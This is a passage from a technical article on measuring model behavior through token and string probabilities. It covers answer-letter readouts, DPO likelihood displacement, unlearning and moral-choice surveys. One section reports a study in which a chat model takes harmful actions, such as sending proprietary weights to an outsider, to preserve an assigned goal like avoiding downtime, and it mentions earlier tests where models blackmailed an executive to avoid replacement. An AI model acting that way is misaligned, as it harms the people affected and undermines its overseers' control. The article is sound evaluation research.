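| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
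| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Comparing overall accuracy misses most of the disagreement between the two readouts. Mistral 7B v0.1 has nearly the same accuracy under both, but the two give different answers to about one question in seven. This matters to a researcher studying how the model responds to particular questions, though not to one interested only in the overall score.

Written answers also changed less than the most probable letter did when the options were reordered. Wang and colleagues put the options for each opinion question in ten orders and measured the entropy of the ten answers, which is zero if the model always gives the same answer. Under the loosest instruction, Llama 2 7B had an average entropy of 1.19 for the most probable letter and 0.41 for the written answer. Some of this consistency is less meaningful, because a model that refuses a question in all ten orders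 also has an entropy of zero.

But refusals are unlikely to explain all of it. The follow-up study repeated the comparison on MMLU, which has far fewer sensitive questions. When the options were reordered, Gemma 7B had an entropy of 0.87 by letter and 0.56 by text. Mistral 7B v0.2, whose letters and text rarely disagreed, had 0.52 for both.

All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and most are small. The trend with size suggests that newer models' written answers would match their most probable letters more often on the same prompts. On sensitive questions, though, the match also depends on how often a model refuses, which can change between versions. Mistral 7B v0.2 refused more than v0.1, probably because it had stronger safety training.

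### When the first token predicts almost nothing

The relation between a first token and a behavior has a simple form. With f for the first token of a reply,

P(S) = Σ p(f) × P(S|f), where the sum runs over all possible first tokens.

A first-token readout gives p(f), the probability that a reply opens with token f, but not the chance that a reply with that opening goes on to show the behavior. If that chance is about the same for every opening, the first-token probabilities contain almost no information about the behavior, however extreme they are.

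Kim and No (2026) measured the second factor for answers to grade-school math problems in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. They ranked the possible first tokens by probability, forced the model to begin with one of them, and let it finish the reply as usual. In the chat version of Google's Gemma 4 31B, the top-ranked token had an average probability of 0.995, and the twentieth had about 0.0000003. The first was about three million times as likely as the twentieth, but the model solved nearly the same share of problems after either one (96.66% and 96.63%).

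The base version of the same model, which has not been trained to chat, spread its probability more widely, and the opening token affected its accuracy more. Accuracy fell from 70.01% when the response opened with the top-ranked token to 55.30% when it opened with the twentieth. Kim and No note that this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage of training. Across nine other comparisons, covering several model families and including the Gemma chat model, the largest drop in accuracy was 6.3 points.

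These first tokens are words such as "First" and "Let", not answer letters, so we would not expect them to determine the answer. But they show that a recent, capable model can be nearly certain of its first token when the choice affects only phrasing. If a chat model is that certain to start with a word other than an answer letter, the readout can only rank letters that share the remaining 0.5% of the probability.

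### Inserting a letter and watching the action

An answer letter is useful only if replies that begin with different letters lead to different behavior. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested this in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba.

In each test situation, a model has an assigned goal and can preserve it only by doing something harmful. Earlier safety tests in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement had the same structure. The 14 goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms range from leaking an internal meeting schedule to canceling an emergency dispatch and knowingly leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm gives 252 conflicts.

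A short prompt states the goal and the harmful action, and offers two lettered options: perform the action and keep the goal, or refuse and lose it. The logit margin d is the harmful letter's logit minus the refusal letter's. If we consider only these two letters, the probability of the harmful one at temperature 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

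Jaipersaud and Creager averaged the margin over ten versions of each prompt, made from five wordings of the question and both orders of the options. Averaging over both orders cancels the effect of a general preference for one letter. If a preference for A adds 1 to the margin when A is the harmful option, it subtracts 1 when A is the refusal.

The researchers had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used its answers to build a scale of importance for the goals and a scale of severity for the harms. A simple sum of the two scores explained about 56% of the variation in margins for conflicts withheld from the fit, while importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. So the margin for a conflict reflects something about its content, but this doesn't yet show that it predicts what the model will do.

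The test of that had two stages:

1. The model answers the short prompt with a single letter, which the researchers either sample from the model or insert themselves.
2. A new message asks the model to act by calling one of two tools, one that carries out the harm and one that declines it. The message adds that the model may follow its earlier answer or reconsider.

Inserting each answer letter in turn shows what follows both letters for every prompt, even when the model would rarely choose one of them. If the model gives the harmful letter a probability of one in a thousand, sampling would take thousands of runs to show what usually follows it.

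Let w be the probability that the model chooses the harmful letter. Let q₁ be the probability of a harmful action after that letter, and q₀ the probability of a harmful action after the refusal letter. The overall probability of a harmful action is then

P(harmful action) = (1 − w) × q₀ + w × q₁.

There are only two possible openings, and the letters were sampled at temperature 0.7, so the first-token formula becomes w = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/0.7)).

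The model took the harmful action after 2,483 of 2,520 inserted harmful letters, and after 71 of 2,520 inserted refusals. After adjusting for the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, Jaipersaud and Creager put q₁ at 98.1% and q₀ at 3.4%. The formula becomes approximately

P(harmful action) = 0.034 + 0.947 × w.

For a conflict with a margin of 1, w is 0.81 and the predicted rate of harmful action is 0.80. Letting q₁ and q₀ differ between conflicts hardly improved predictions for conflicts left out of the fit, so using the same two values for every conflict works almost as well. Most of the conflicts were also easy to predict, because 197 of the 252 had harmful-action rates close to 0 or 1.

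Replacing the first token changed the outcome here by about 95 percentage points, compared with 0.03 percentage points for the math openings in Gemma.

A preference may not explain this agreement. If the model had a settled preference against some harm, it should often have reconsidered after a harmful letter was inserted, especially since the prompt allowed it to. It almost never did, and how strongly it had favored the letter made little difference. The action seems to depend on the letter in the transcript, not on what made that letter likely. If so, the margin predicts the action mainly because it determines how often each letter appears in the transcript.

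Showing that the margin predicts an action by itself would require the model to act on the short prompt without giving a letter first. None of the eight formats in the study had the model do this.

### The same conflicts without a letter

Jaipersaud and Creager then placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios and gave the relevant facts for each in a single prompt. The model answered with a letter, a sentence describing its next action, or a tool call. A language model sorted the sentences and tool calls into harmful actions, refusals and other responses, such as passing the decision to someone else or finding a safe alternative. The rate is therefore based on what the responses mean, and other researchers call this quantity an action likelihood.

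Each conflict also had a simulated mailbox, in which the model acted through a series of tool calls. In the easiest version, the messages were already open and a note named the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. The middle version omitted the note. In the hardest version, the messages were unopened, so the model had to find the facts as well as work out what they implied.

The overall harmful rate is the share of responses that reach either of the two outcomes, harm or refusal, multiplied by the share of those that are harmful:

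| Format | Reached either outcome | Harmful share of those | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, letter | 1 (by design) | .375 | .375 |
| Scenario, free text | .917 | .521 | .478 |
| Scenario, tool call | .869 | .849 | .738 |
| Mailbox, harmful action named | .768 | .590 | .453 |
| Mailbox, messages open | .585 | .434 | .254 |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | .158 | .176 | .028 |

The scenario changed the answers even when the model still replied with a letter. The margins in the scenarios were roughly 1.10 times the margins on the short prompts, minus 7.53. A conflict with a margin of 7 on the short prompt, where harm is almost certain, would have a margin of about 0.2 in a scenario, which is close to even odds. The order of the conflicts was more stable, with a rank correlation of .69. A short lettered prompt can therefore roughly indicate which conflicts are riskier for this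 model, but not how often it will do harm in any one.

Switching from a letter to free text or a tool call had the opposite effect and raised the harmful rate. A letter can only express harm or refusal, so the fairest comparison includes only the responses that ended in one of those two outcomes. Among these, the harmful share was .375 by letter, .521 in free text and .849 by tool call. Tool calls ended in harm or refusal slightly less often than free-text replies did, so their higher harmful rate comes entirely from the model choosing harm over refusal more often.

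The probability of an answer letter can differ greatly from what the model writes or does. In one conflict, the model could avoid ten minutes offline by transferring proprietary model weights to an unauthorized outside party. The harmful letter had a probability of 0.84 on the short prompt but below 0.001 in all ten versions of the scenario, which suggested that the model would almost certainly refuse there. Yet it chose the harmful action in all ten free-text answers to the same scenario and in all ten tool calls.

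The response format may not fully explain this reversal, because the closing questions also differed in content. The lettered question included an option that restated the harm plainly, using the word "unauthorized", just before the model answered. The free-text question did not restate the harm, and one of the model's replies proposed sending the "Orion checkpoint bundle" to an accreditation panel, although the scenario had stated earlier that no outside reviewer was allowed to have it.

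The comparison between free text and tool calls has a similar weakness. The free-text prompt included a reminder that the model could refuse or escalate. The tool-call prompt included a tool that could record a refusal, but no written reminder. Some of the rise from .478 to .738 could be due to this difference. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with the same description of the harm and the same reminder in every format.

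The probability of an answer letter is still a valid measure of how the model tends to answer the lettered question. But a disposition depends on the prompts, and the lettered question is a different prompt from the one that asks for a tool call. It would therefore be a mistake to report the letter's probability as the probability that an agent with tools would send the weights.

### A low rate because the model did not look

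The mailbox results show the opposite risk, that a realistic test makes a behavior look rarer than it would be if the model understood its situation. The rate of harmful behavior fell from .453 to .254 when the note was removed, and to .028 when the model had to open the messages itself. Someone who saw only the last figure might conclude that the model nearly always refuses to do harm.

In the hardest version, 84% of the runs ended in neither harm nor refusal. In one, the model listed its inbox, opened a message about a contact address, and closed the task because it saw nothing that needed attention. It never read about the threat to its goal. For 25 of the 94 conflicts, none of the twenty runs ended in harm or refusal.

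The harmful share among runs that reached an outcome also fell, from .590 to .434 and then to .176. This could mean that the model became more inclined to refuse, but the evidence is weaker. The decline holds for the 94 conflicts tested, but when Jaipersaud and Creager accounted for the other goals and harms they might have chosen, their 95% intervals for both steps included zero, while the intervals for the fall in runs that reached any outcome excluded it.

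So the .028 probably measures how thoroughly the model reads its mail more than how it weighs goals against harms. A more capable agent that weighs them the same way could have a much higher harmful rate because it would find these conflicts more often.

The judge adds some uncertainty. One of the researchers labeled 30 mailbox runs without seeing the judge's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 25. They matched on all ten runs from the hardest version but only six of ten from the middle one. In three of the five mismatches, the judge labeled a polite request from the model as a threat, so the .254 may be somewhat too high. The sample contained only three refusals, too few to show whether the judge recognizes them reliably. It also contained no replies to the single-prompt scenarios, so it can't confirm the rates for free text and tool calls.

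All the figures come from one 2024-generation model. The method would work for any model whose token probabilities are available, but the numbers may differ. It would be especially risky to assume that other models follow an inserted letter 98% of the time.

### Preferences that did not improve the work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) studied seven newer models and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the two-stage test. It examined a popular way of measuring what a model values, in which the researcher repeatedly asks the model to choose between two outcomes, such as saving a thousand people from one country or a thousand from another, and fits a ranking to the answers. The rankings were highly coherent, and on average they predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fit.

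They then tested whether these preferences would motivate the models. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese to English. The prompt described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two resulting texts without knowing which outcome each prompt had promised.

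If the models had tried harder for outcomes they preferred, the first version should have won more often. It won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a statistically reliable improvement, but this is weak evidence by itself, because each combination had at most 300 comparisons and needed a win rate of roughly 59% to qualify. The overall average is more convincing because its interval is consistent with at most a small effect.

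Quality could vary on these tasks and the judges could see the difference, so the failure had another cause. When the prompt urged the model to make a strong effort, its work won 76.8% of comparisons, and 25 of the 28 combinations improved reliably. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2%. The stated outcome could also affect quality. When winning would benefit a harmful cause, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work done with no cause named, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals.

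The models also had room to improve, since the effort instruction produced better work than the ordinary prompt. Work for a highly ranked outcome was no better than work from the ordinary prompt. Larger differences in preference did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help.

### Are the two results compatible?

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of behavior. In the two-stage test, the letter and the action are about the same two options, and the letter is still in the transcript when the model acts. In the writing experiment, the preference is measured with separate prompts, and the behavior is the quality of a text whose only connection to the outcome is an imaginary sponsor. A model could consistently choose to save giant pandas, and call the tool that saves them, without writing a better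 essay to help them.

An earlier study fits this explanation. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice and refusals are choices between options, so it makes sense that they resemble a forced choice more than effort does. However, the two-stage test and the writing experiment used different models, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

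The results would conflict if both measured one general preference that guides everything a model does, but Jaipersaud and Creager's data count against such a preference in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Given the same scenario about leaking weights, the model refused with near certainty when answering by letter but caused harm in every tool call, which is hard to explain with a single stable ranking of the two outcomes.

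Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which seem misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the worry is that a model will secretly work harder for outcomes it favors, but much less reassuring when the model has to make the choice itself. For example, a model that sends proprietary weights to an outsider causes harm whether or not it would have written a better essay in order to stay online.

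## Can training make a phrase rarer and leave the behavior in place?

Suppose a model has four possible responses to a prompt. Three are different wordings of the same behavior, and the fourth is a refusal. A developer trains the model until the first wording has almost no probability, and the other three responses become proportionally more likely.

| | First wording | Second wording | Third wording | Refusal | Behavior in total |
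|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After | 0.001 | 0.187 | 0.125 | 0.687 | 0.313 |

The log-probability of the first wording falls by 5.3, making it 200 times rarer. The behavior probability falls only from 0.45 to 0.31. The change in behavior accounts for 0.36 of the 5.3, and the change in wording share accounts for the rest.

How far the behavior falls depends on where the phrase's lost probability goes. The behavior probability would have dropped to 0.251 if all of it had gone to the refusal, and stayed at 0.45 if all of it had gone to the other two wordings.

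The mismatch is larger when the target string has a small share of the behavior to begin with. If training removes a string with probability p and everything else grows in proportion, the new behavior probability is

(P(S) − p) / (1 − p).

Removing one of model A's 300 equally likely wordings lowers the probability of the behavior from 0.3000 to 0.2993 and the log-probability of that wording to minus infinity.

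### Training does not rescale evenly

The probabilities of the other responses grow in proportion only if training lowers one logit and leaves the rest unchanged. Real training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change reduces the loss (the number that training minimizes) fastest. Even if training could act directly on the four logits in the example, the gradient would change all of them. To lower log p(s), a step of size η changes the target's logit by −η(1 − p(s)) and the logit of every other response v by +η p(v). The logits of the most likely alternatives therefore rise the most.

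With η = 1, a single step lowers the probability of the first wording in the example from 0.20 to 0.07. The refusal's probability rises from 0.55 to 0.72 because it was the most likely response. The other two wordings become slightly less likely, and the behavior probability ends at 0.28.

If we swap two of the starting values, the second wording starts with a probability of 0.55 and the refusal with 0.15. The same step still lowers the first wording from 0.20 to 0.07, but the second wording rises to 0.72 and the refusal falls to 0.13. The behavior probability rises from 0.85 to 0.87. The string log-probability falls by 1.08 in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the behavior became rarer or more common.

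Researchers call this shift of probability towards already likely responses the squeezing effect. It can happen even when the target already has almost no probability. Suppose the target has probability 0.001 and the other responses have 0.60, 0.25 and 0.149. One step of the same size raises the top response to 0.69 and lowers the second from 0.25 to 0.20, so nearly all of the gain comes from responses that training did not target. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, also traces the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already finds unlikely.

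In a real model, the same parameters produce the logits of every response, so lowering one response also changes others directly. Ren and Sutherland described this with a formula that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, restate for one small training step:

change in log p(y) ≈ −η × A × K × G.

G is how much the loss pushes each logit up or down on the training text. K measures how much a change made for the training text affects the response y. A accounts for the softmax, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

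The formula helps explain why training that lowers the probability of a target text can make its paraphrases either more or less likely. A paraphrase is often one of the most likely alternatives, so the softmax tends to raise its probability when the target's falls. But the model probably processes the two texts in similar ways, so some of the training that lowers the target also lowers the paraphrase. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the texts, and measuring only the target won't show which it is.

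The formula assumes that the training texts are fixed, so it doesn't directly cover methods that train a model on responses it generates during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the approach to one such method, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too often, applies the formula only to the first token of a response, because whole sequences are more complicated. This is a big simplification for studying behavior, since the first token sometimes predicts very little about the rest of the response.

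### Preferred answers that become less likely

One would expect training to raise the probability of the answers it rewards. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training chat models, doesn't guarantee this. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred, and its loss depends on the gap

log p(preferred) − log p(dispreferred).

The loss improves whenever the gap widens, even if both probabilities fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred response's log-probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Benign displacement mostly lowers the wording share, while catastrophic displacement lowers the behavior probability.

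Razin and colleagues tested this in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt gave a statement from the model-written tests of Perez and colleagues and asked whether the model would say it, and the model answered with a single token. After a short period of ordinary training, Razin and colleagues ran 100 steps of DPO on just one prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts.

Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its largest drop, or by 3.5 in log-probability. But the model still said yes. By the end of training, three variants of the word ("yes" with and without a leading space, and "Yes" with one) had gained about 0.97 in total probability. A reader would hardly notice the difference. Adding the probabilities of these variants to that of "Yes" would have prevented the mistaken conclusion that the model had stopped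 saying yes.

With a second pair of answers, training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its largest drop. Five steps into training, the opposite answer, "Yes", had gained 0.40 on average. By step 25 this reversal had ended, and "no" and "No" with a leading space had gained 0.99 between them. The probability of the exact string "No" would have been a poor guide to the model's behavior at either point.

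### How preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

The softmax alone can't explain this reversal. For two single-token answers to the same prompt, the effects of raising one answer's probability and lowering the other's cancel out on every other token's logit. If training acted directly on the logits, the preferred answer's probability could only rise.

It can lose because a model computes its logits from shared quantities. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and compares it with a list of numbers for each token. In a simplified version with one number per token, suppose "No" has the number −2, "Never" −3 and "Yes" +2. A token's logit is its number multiplied by a value h that the model computes from the prompt, plus a constant.

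To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training has to raise h. Raising it by 0.5 lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 1.5, but raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" started with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, they now have probabilities of 0.39, 0.12 and 0.49. The loss has improved because "No" is now 3.3 times as likely as "Never", up from 2 times, but the model's most likely answer has changed from "No" to "Yes".

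Razin and colleagues derive the same kind of rule for real vectors, which have many dimensions. The tokens that gain most have vectors that point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. When the two answers mean nearly the same thing, this subtraction can remove most of what their vectors share, including the part that means "no".

For longer responses, they derive a score of how similarly the model represents the two texts. With H⁺ for the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and H⁻ for the same sum in the dispreferred one, the score is

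CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|².

They ranked pairs from a general preference dataset by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred responses fell in log-probability, though in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls, so we can't tell which strings will lose probability from overlap in wording alone.

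### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. Since the models already refused most of the time, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, so much of the DPO training consisted of making one refusal less likely relative to another.

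Training intended solely to make two models refuse requests made them refuse less often. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates fell by similar amounts on requests left out of the training.

In this case the string measure gave the right direction, because the log-probability of the preferred responses fell along with the refusal rate. But the log-probability fell by 48.1 on average in Llama, while the overall refusal rate fell by a factor of 2.2, or 0.8 on the log scale. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an average of logarithms. Even so, most of the 48.1 probably reflects a change in how the model refuses.

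Changing the training data or the loss broke the link between the string measure and the behavior:

| Training | Change in log-probability, Llama | Change in log-probability, Gemma | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus a term that raises the preferred response | +28.6 | +20.2 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | Did not fall |
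| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity | −27.7 | −45.7 | Rose more than with the added term |

In the last row, the preferred responses became about a trillion times less likely in Llama, going by the average log-probability, yet the model refused more often than before. Choosing a training method by the log-probability of its preferred refusals would have favored the added term over the filtered data, although the filtered data produced more refusals. The rows use different training pairs, so the log-probabilities don't all describe the same strings, but this doesn't explain how the log-probabilities could fall so far while refusals increased.

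The filtering result comes from a small experiment with about 370 training requests, so 5% is roughly 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved models in general use, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless. The clearest failures they report come from pairs of very similar responses, and a developer could avoid many of those by pairing each refusal with a response that complies.

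### Removing one statement of a fact

Developers sometimes need to remove knowledge from a model, such as private information about a person. They can retrain the model from scratch without that data, but this takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed methods that need less, known as unlearning. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make a given text less likely. A gentler version, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes smaller updates on texts whose probability has already fallen a long way.

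Both methods act on particular strings, but the developer usually wants to remove a fact. Li and colleagues tested this difference on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the researchers' training.

One question was which language an author called Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The reported probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the original wording, fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

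Li and colleagues give seven more examples from a larger model, but these are weaker evidence than they appear. One shows a real failure to forget, because the model still names the book "The Village That Vanished" although the reported probability of the original sentence is only 0.17. In three others, the answer mostly repeats information from the question, such as that an author grew up in Taipei, so a model that had never seen the data could have written much the same.

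In a broader and more informative test, they generated a range of responses from the original model and sorted them by probability. A language model judged the most likely ones to be closest in meaning to the original answers. During unlearning with either gradient ascent or NPO, these likely responses at first gained probability as the target lost it. Under NPO this pattern persisted, and the model's answers stayed considerably closer to the originals than those of a model retrained without the data.

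Standard scores can miss this difference. NPO with an extra term to protect other knowledge received a forgetting score of 0.58 on the 1B version of Llama 3.2, the same as the retrained model. That score combines four measures, one of which is the probability of a paraphrased answer. One paraphrase is better than none, but the score still leaves out every other way of stating the fact.

### When the top answer is clean

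Another common test is to ask the unlearned model each question once, with greedy decoding, and check whether the answer reveals the fact. This test doesn't depend on one target string, but it covers only one response per question. In the four-response example, greedy decoding gives the refusal before and after training. The test would suggest that the behavior never occurs, when its true rate is 45% before training and 31% after.

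Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared greedy answers with sampled ones. Their first test used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword, such as a character's name. The greedy answers suggested the model had forgotten the books, but sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the leak probability was above 10%.

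The limit is a confidence bound, so it depends on the number of samples as well as the number of leaks. With no leaks in 28 samples, a 95% upper bound is still slightly above 10%, so the model did not necessarily leak more than 10% of the time on 38% of the questions. Still, the greedy test could not rule out substantial leakage, and the correct answers in the samples show that some leakage occurred.

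The greedy test was more accurate in another of their experiments. They used TOFU again, with a small model called Phi-1.5, and measured leakage by ROUGE-L. The greedy answers scored 0.32 after gradient ascent and 0.33 after a related method, gradient difference. The average score of sampled answers matched the greedy score for both methods, but individual samples varied a lot, and some revealed much more than the average. Whether this matters depends on the secret, since a password is exposed even if only one answer in fifty contains it.

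Sampling does not fix a scoring method that depends on wording. "She mainly writes in English" scored only 0.20 on ROUGE-L, so a model could give that answer every time and appear to have forgotten most of the fact. A good test of unlearning has to sample many responses and judge them by meaning. Scholten and colleagues' keyword test comes closer to this for questions with short answers.

One unlearning method aims to reduce leaks in sampled answers by adding a training term that makes the model's output less varied on questions it should forget. The samples then resemble the greedy answer, so either nearly all of them will leak the fact or nearly none will, depending on whether the greedy answer does. Reducing variety also concentrates the behavior on fewer wordings, which makes a single string's probability a better measure of it.

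### Lowering every wording together

Training can also reduce a behavior across its wordings, and the crudest way to do this is to damage the model. When Li and colleagues ran gradient ascent for long enough, the target's probability fell to zero, and the model answered every question, even which city the Acropolis is in, by repeating the word "always". The low string probability was an accurate sign that the model no longer revealed the fact, but the model could no longer answer anything else either.

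Li and colleagues propose two less destructive methods. Their sequence method samples several confident answers from the model and adds them to the texts it should forget, so training lowers the probability of many wordings at once. At each position in the answer, their token method splits the downward push between the target token and the tokens that currently have the highest probability.

In the measurements, both methods steadily lowered the log-probability of the target and the likely alternatives together. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the model trained with the token method output that she writes in a Taiwanese dialect, which is false but doesn't reveal the fact. The model trained with the sequence method produced a long, partly unintelligible sentence that named no language. Here the target's log-probability and the behavior fell together because the training had affected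 the likely alternatives as well as the target.

Their explanation for the token method seems incomplete. If training acted directly on the logits, gradient ascent would raise the logit of a likely alternative v by η p(v). The token method changes this to

η p(v) × (1 − λ/M),

where λ is the weight on the alternatives and M is the total probability of the likely tokens. Their best setting for an 8B model was λ = 0.2. When M is close to 1, the alternatives still get about 80% of their original upward push. The fall in their probability must therefore come mostly from something else, probably from the parameters they share with the target.

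The improvement over NPO is also modest on the standard scores. When the 8B model had to forget 1% of the authors, the forgetting score was 0.37 for the sequence method and 0.31 for NPO, compared with 0.53 for retraining. When it had to forget 10%, the scores were 0.58 and 0.57.

The judge's ratings are also inconclusive. Li and colleagues tell the judge that higher similarity scores mean more successful unlearning, but also that the highest score means the answer has the same meaning as the original. These instructions contradict each other, so it's hard to know what the ratings measure. The falling probabilities of the alternatives are better evidence that the methods work.

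### Behavior on other prompts

These tests all compare wordings on the same or very similar prompts. Training could also remove a behavior from the tested prompts and leave it elsewhere. For example, a model can express prejudice directly in a statement about a group or indirectly in how it treats someone. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) connects models' prejudice about how people speak with the decisions they make about those people.

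Suppose a developer trains a model to stop making insulting statements about speakers of some dialect, then checks the log-probability of one such statement after a direct question. This test doesn't measure whether the model recommends those speakers for worse jobs. Even summing over all wordings of the insult wouldn't measure that, because the job recommendation is a different behavior on a different prompt. The developer would have to give the model job applications that differ only in dialect and compare its recommendations.

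A phrase can also survive training while the behavior becomes rarer. In the four-response example, training could leave the first wording, the target, at 0.20 and reduce the other two to 0.001 each, with the refusal taking the rest. The target's log-probability would not change, but the behavior would fall from 45% to about 20%. A phrase can also survive as an answer to one kind of question without affecting what the model does elsewhere, like the stated preferences in Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment. If a developer finds that a worrying answer is still likely after training, the next step is to test whether the model acts on it where that would cause harm.

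## How can probability be added up across wordings with the same meaning?

A single phrase can miss most of a behavior, so the obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of every response that shows it. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, define such a sum for moral choices. In one of their scenarios, a driver approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the street, and can either slow down or accelerate. A model can choose to slow down in a great many different texts, and the "action likelihood" is the total probability of all of them. With x for the question and c(a) for the set of token sequences that choose action a,

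P(a|x) = Σ p(s|x), where the sum runs over all s in c(a).

This is the behavior probability P(S), where the behavior is choosing a. It includes every wording, while the PMI correction adjusts the score of one wording.

The wording of the question can change the answer too. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also define a "marginal action likelihood", which averages the action likelihood over different ways of asking:

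P(a|Z) = Σ P(a|z) × p(z), where the sum runs over the question forms z, and p(z) is the weight of each form.

Nobody can compute the first sum exactly. With Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion two-token sequences and 10⁴⁵ ten-token sequences, and someone would have to decide which of them mean choosing the action. Outside researchers also couldn't get token probabilities at the time for some of the models in the study, including GPT-4.

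Scherrer and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling. They draw M responses, assign each one to an action, and take the fraction assigned to action a. The typical error of this fraction is √(P(1 − P)/M), where P is the true probability of a. For a given P and M, this error doesn't depend on how many wordings the action has.

### A survey of moral choices

Their survey has 1,367 scenarios. In 687 of them one action is clearly better, and the other 680 are dilemmas, such as whether to help a dying parent end her life. They gave the survey to 28 models and asked about each scenario in six forms, using three templates, each with the two actions in both orders. They drew five responses per form for the clear cases and ten for the dilemmas, all at temperature 1.

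In the clear cases, most models strongly favored the commonsense action. The exceptions often involved games. For example, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck. In the dilemmas, most models were uncertain, but a few, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, typically split their probability about 80 to 20 between the two actions.

The published numbers differ from the definition because Scherrer and colleagues excluded invalid answers. This can make a model that almost always declines to choose appear to have a clear preference, as can happen when Santurkar and colleagues leave out the option "Refused". If a model gave no valid answer to some form of a question, Scherrer and colleagues set the value to 0.5, the same as for a model that is evenly split. They also changed the prompts to tell models not to reply that they cannot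 answer moral questions. These choices make sense for comparing preferences between two actions, but they would make the numbers misleading as a measure of how often a model gives a certain piece of advice.

### Which ways of asking should count?

The analyst has to choose the question forms and their weights, and Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that different choices can lead to different conclusions. They weighted their forms equally. Suppose a model chooses some action with probability 0.9 under one form, 0.5 under another and 0.1 under a third. The equal-weight average is 0.5. If 80% of users ask in the third form and 10% in each of the others, the average weighted by usage is 0.22.

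An average of 0.5 could also come from a model that chooses each action half the time under every template. To tell these cases apart, Scherrer and colleagues measure how far the answers to each template differ from the average. Three small OpenAI models were fairly certain under any one template but inconsistent between templates. Some small models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, were consistently uncertain. But five samples per template is very few for this measurement. A model that is evenly split under every template will still give five answers that divide 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 more than a third of the time, which makes it look less consistent than it is.

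All six forms also list the two actions, so the average doesn't cover cases where a user describes a problem and asks for advice without suggesting any options.

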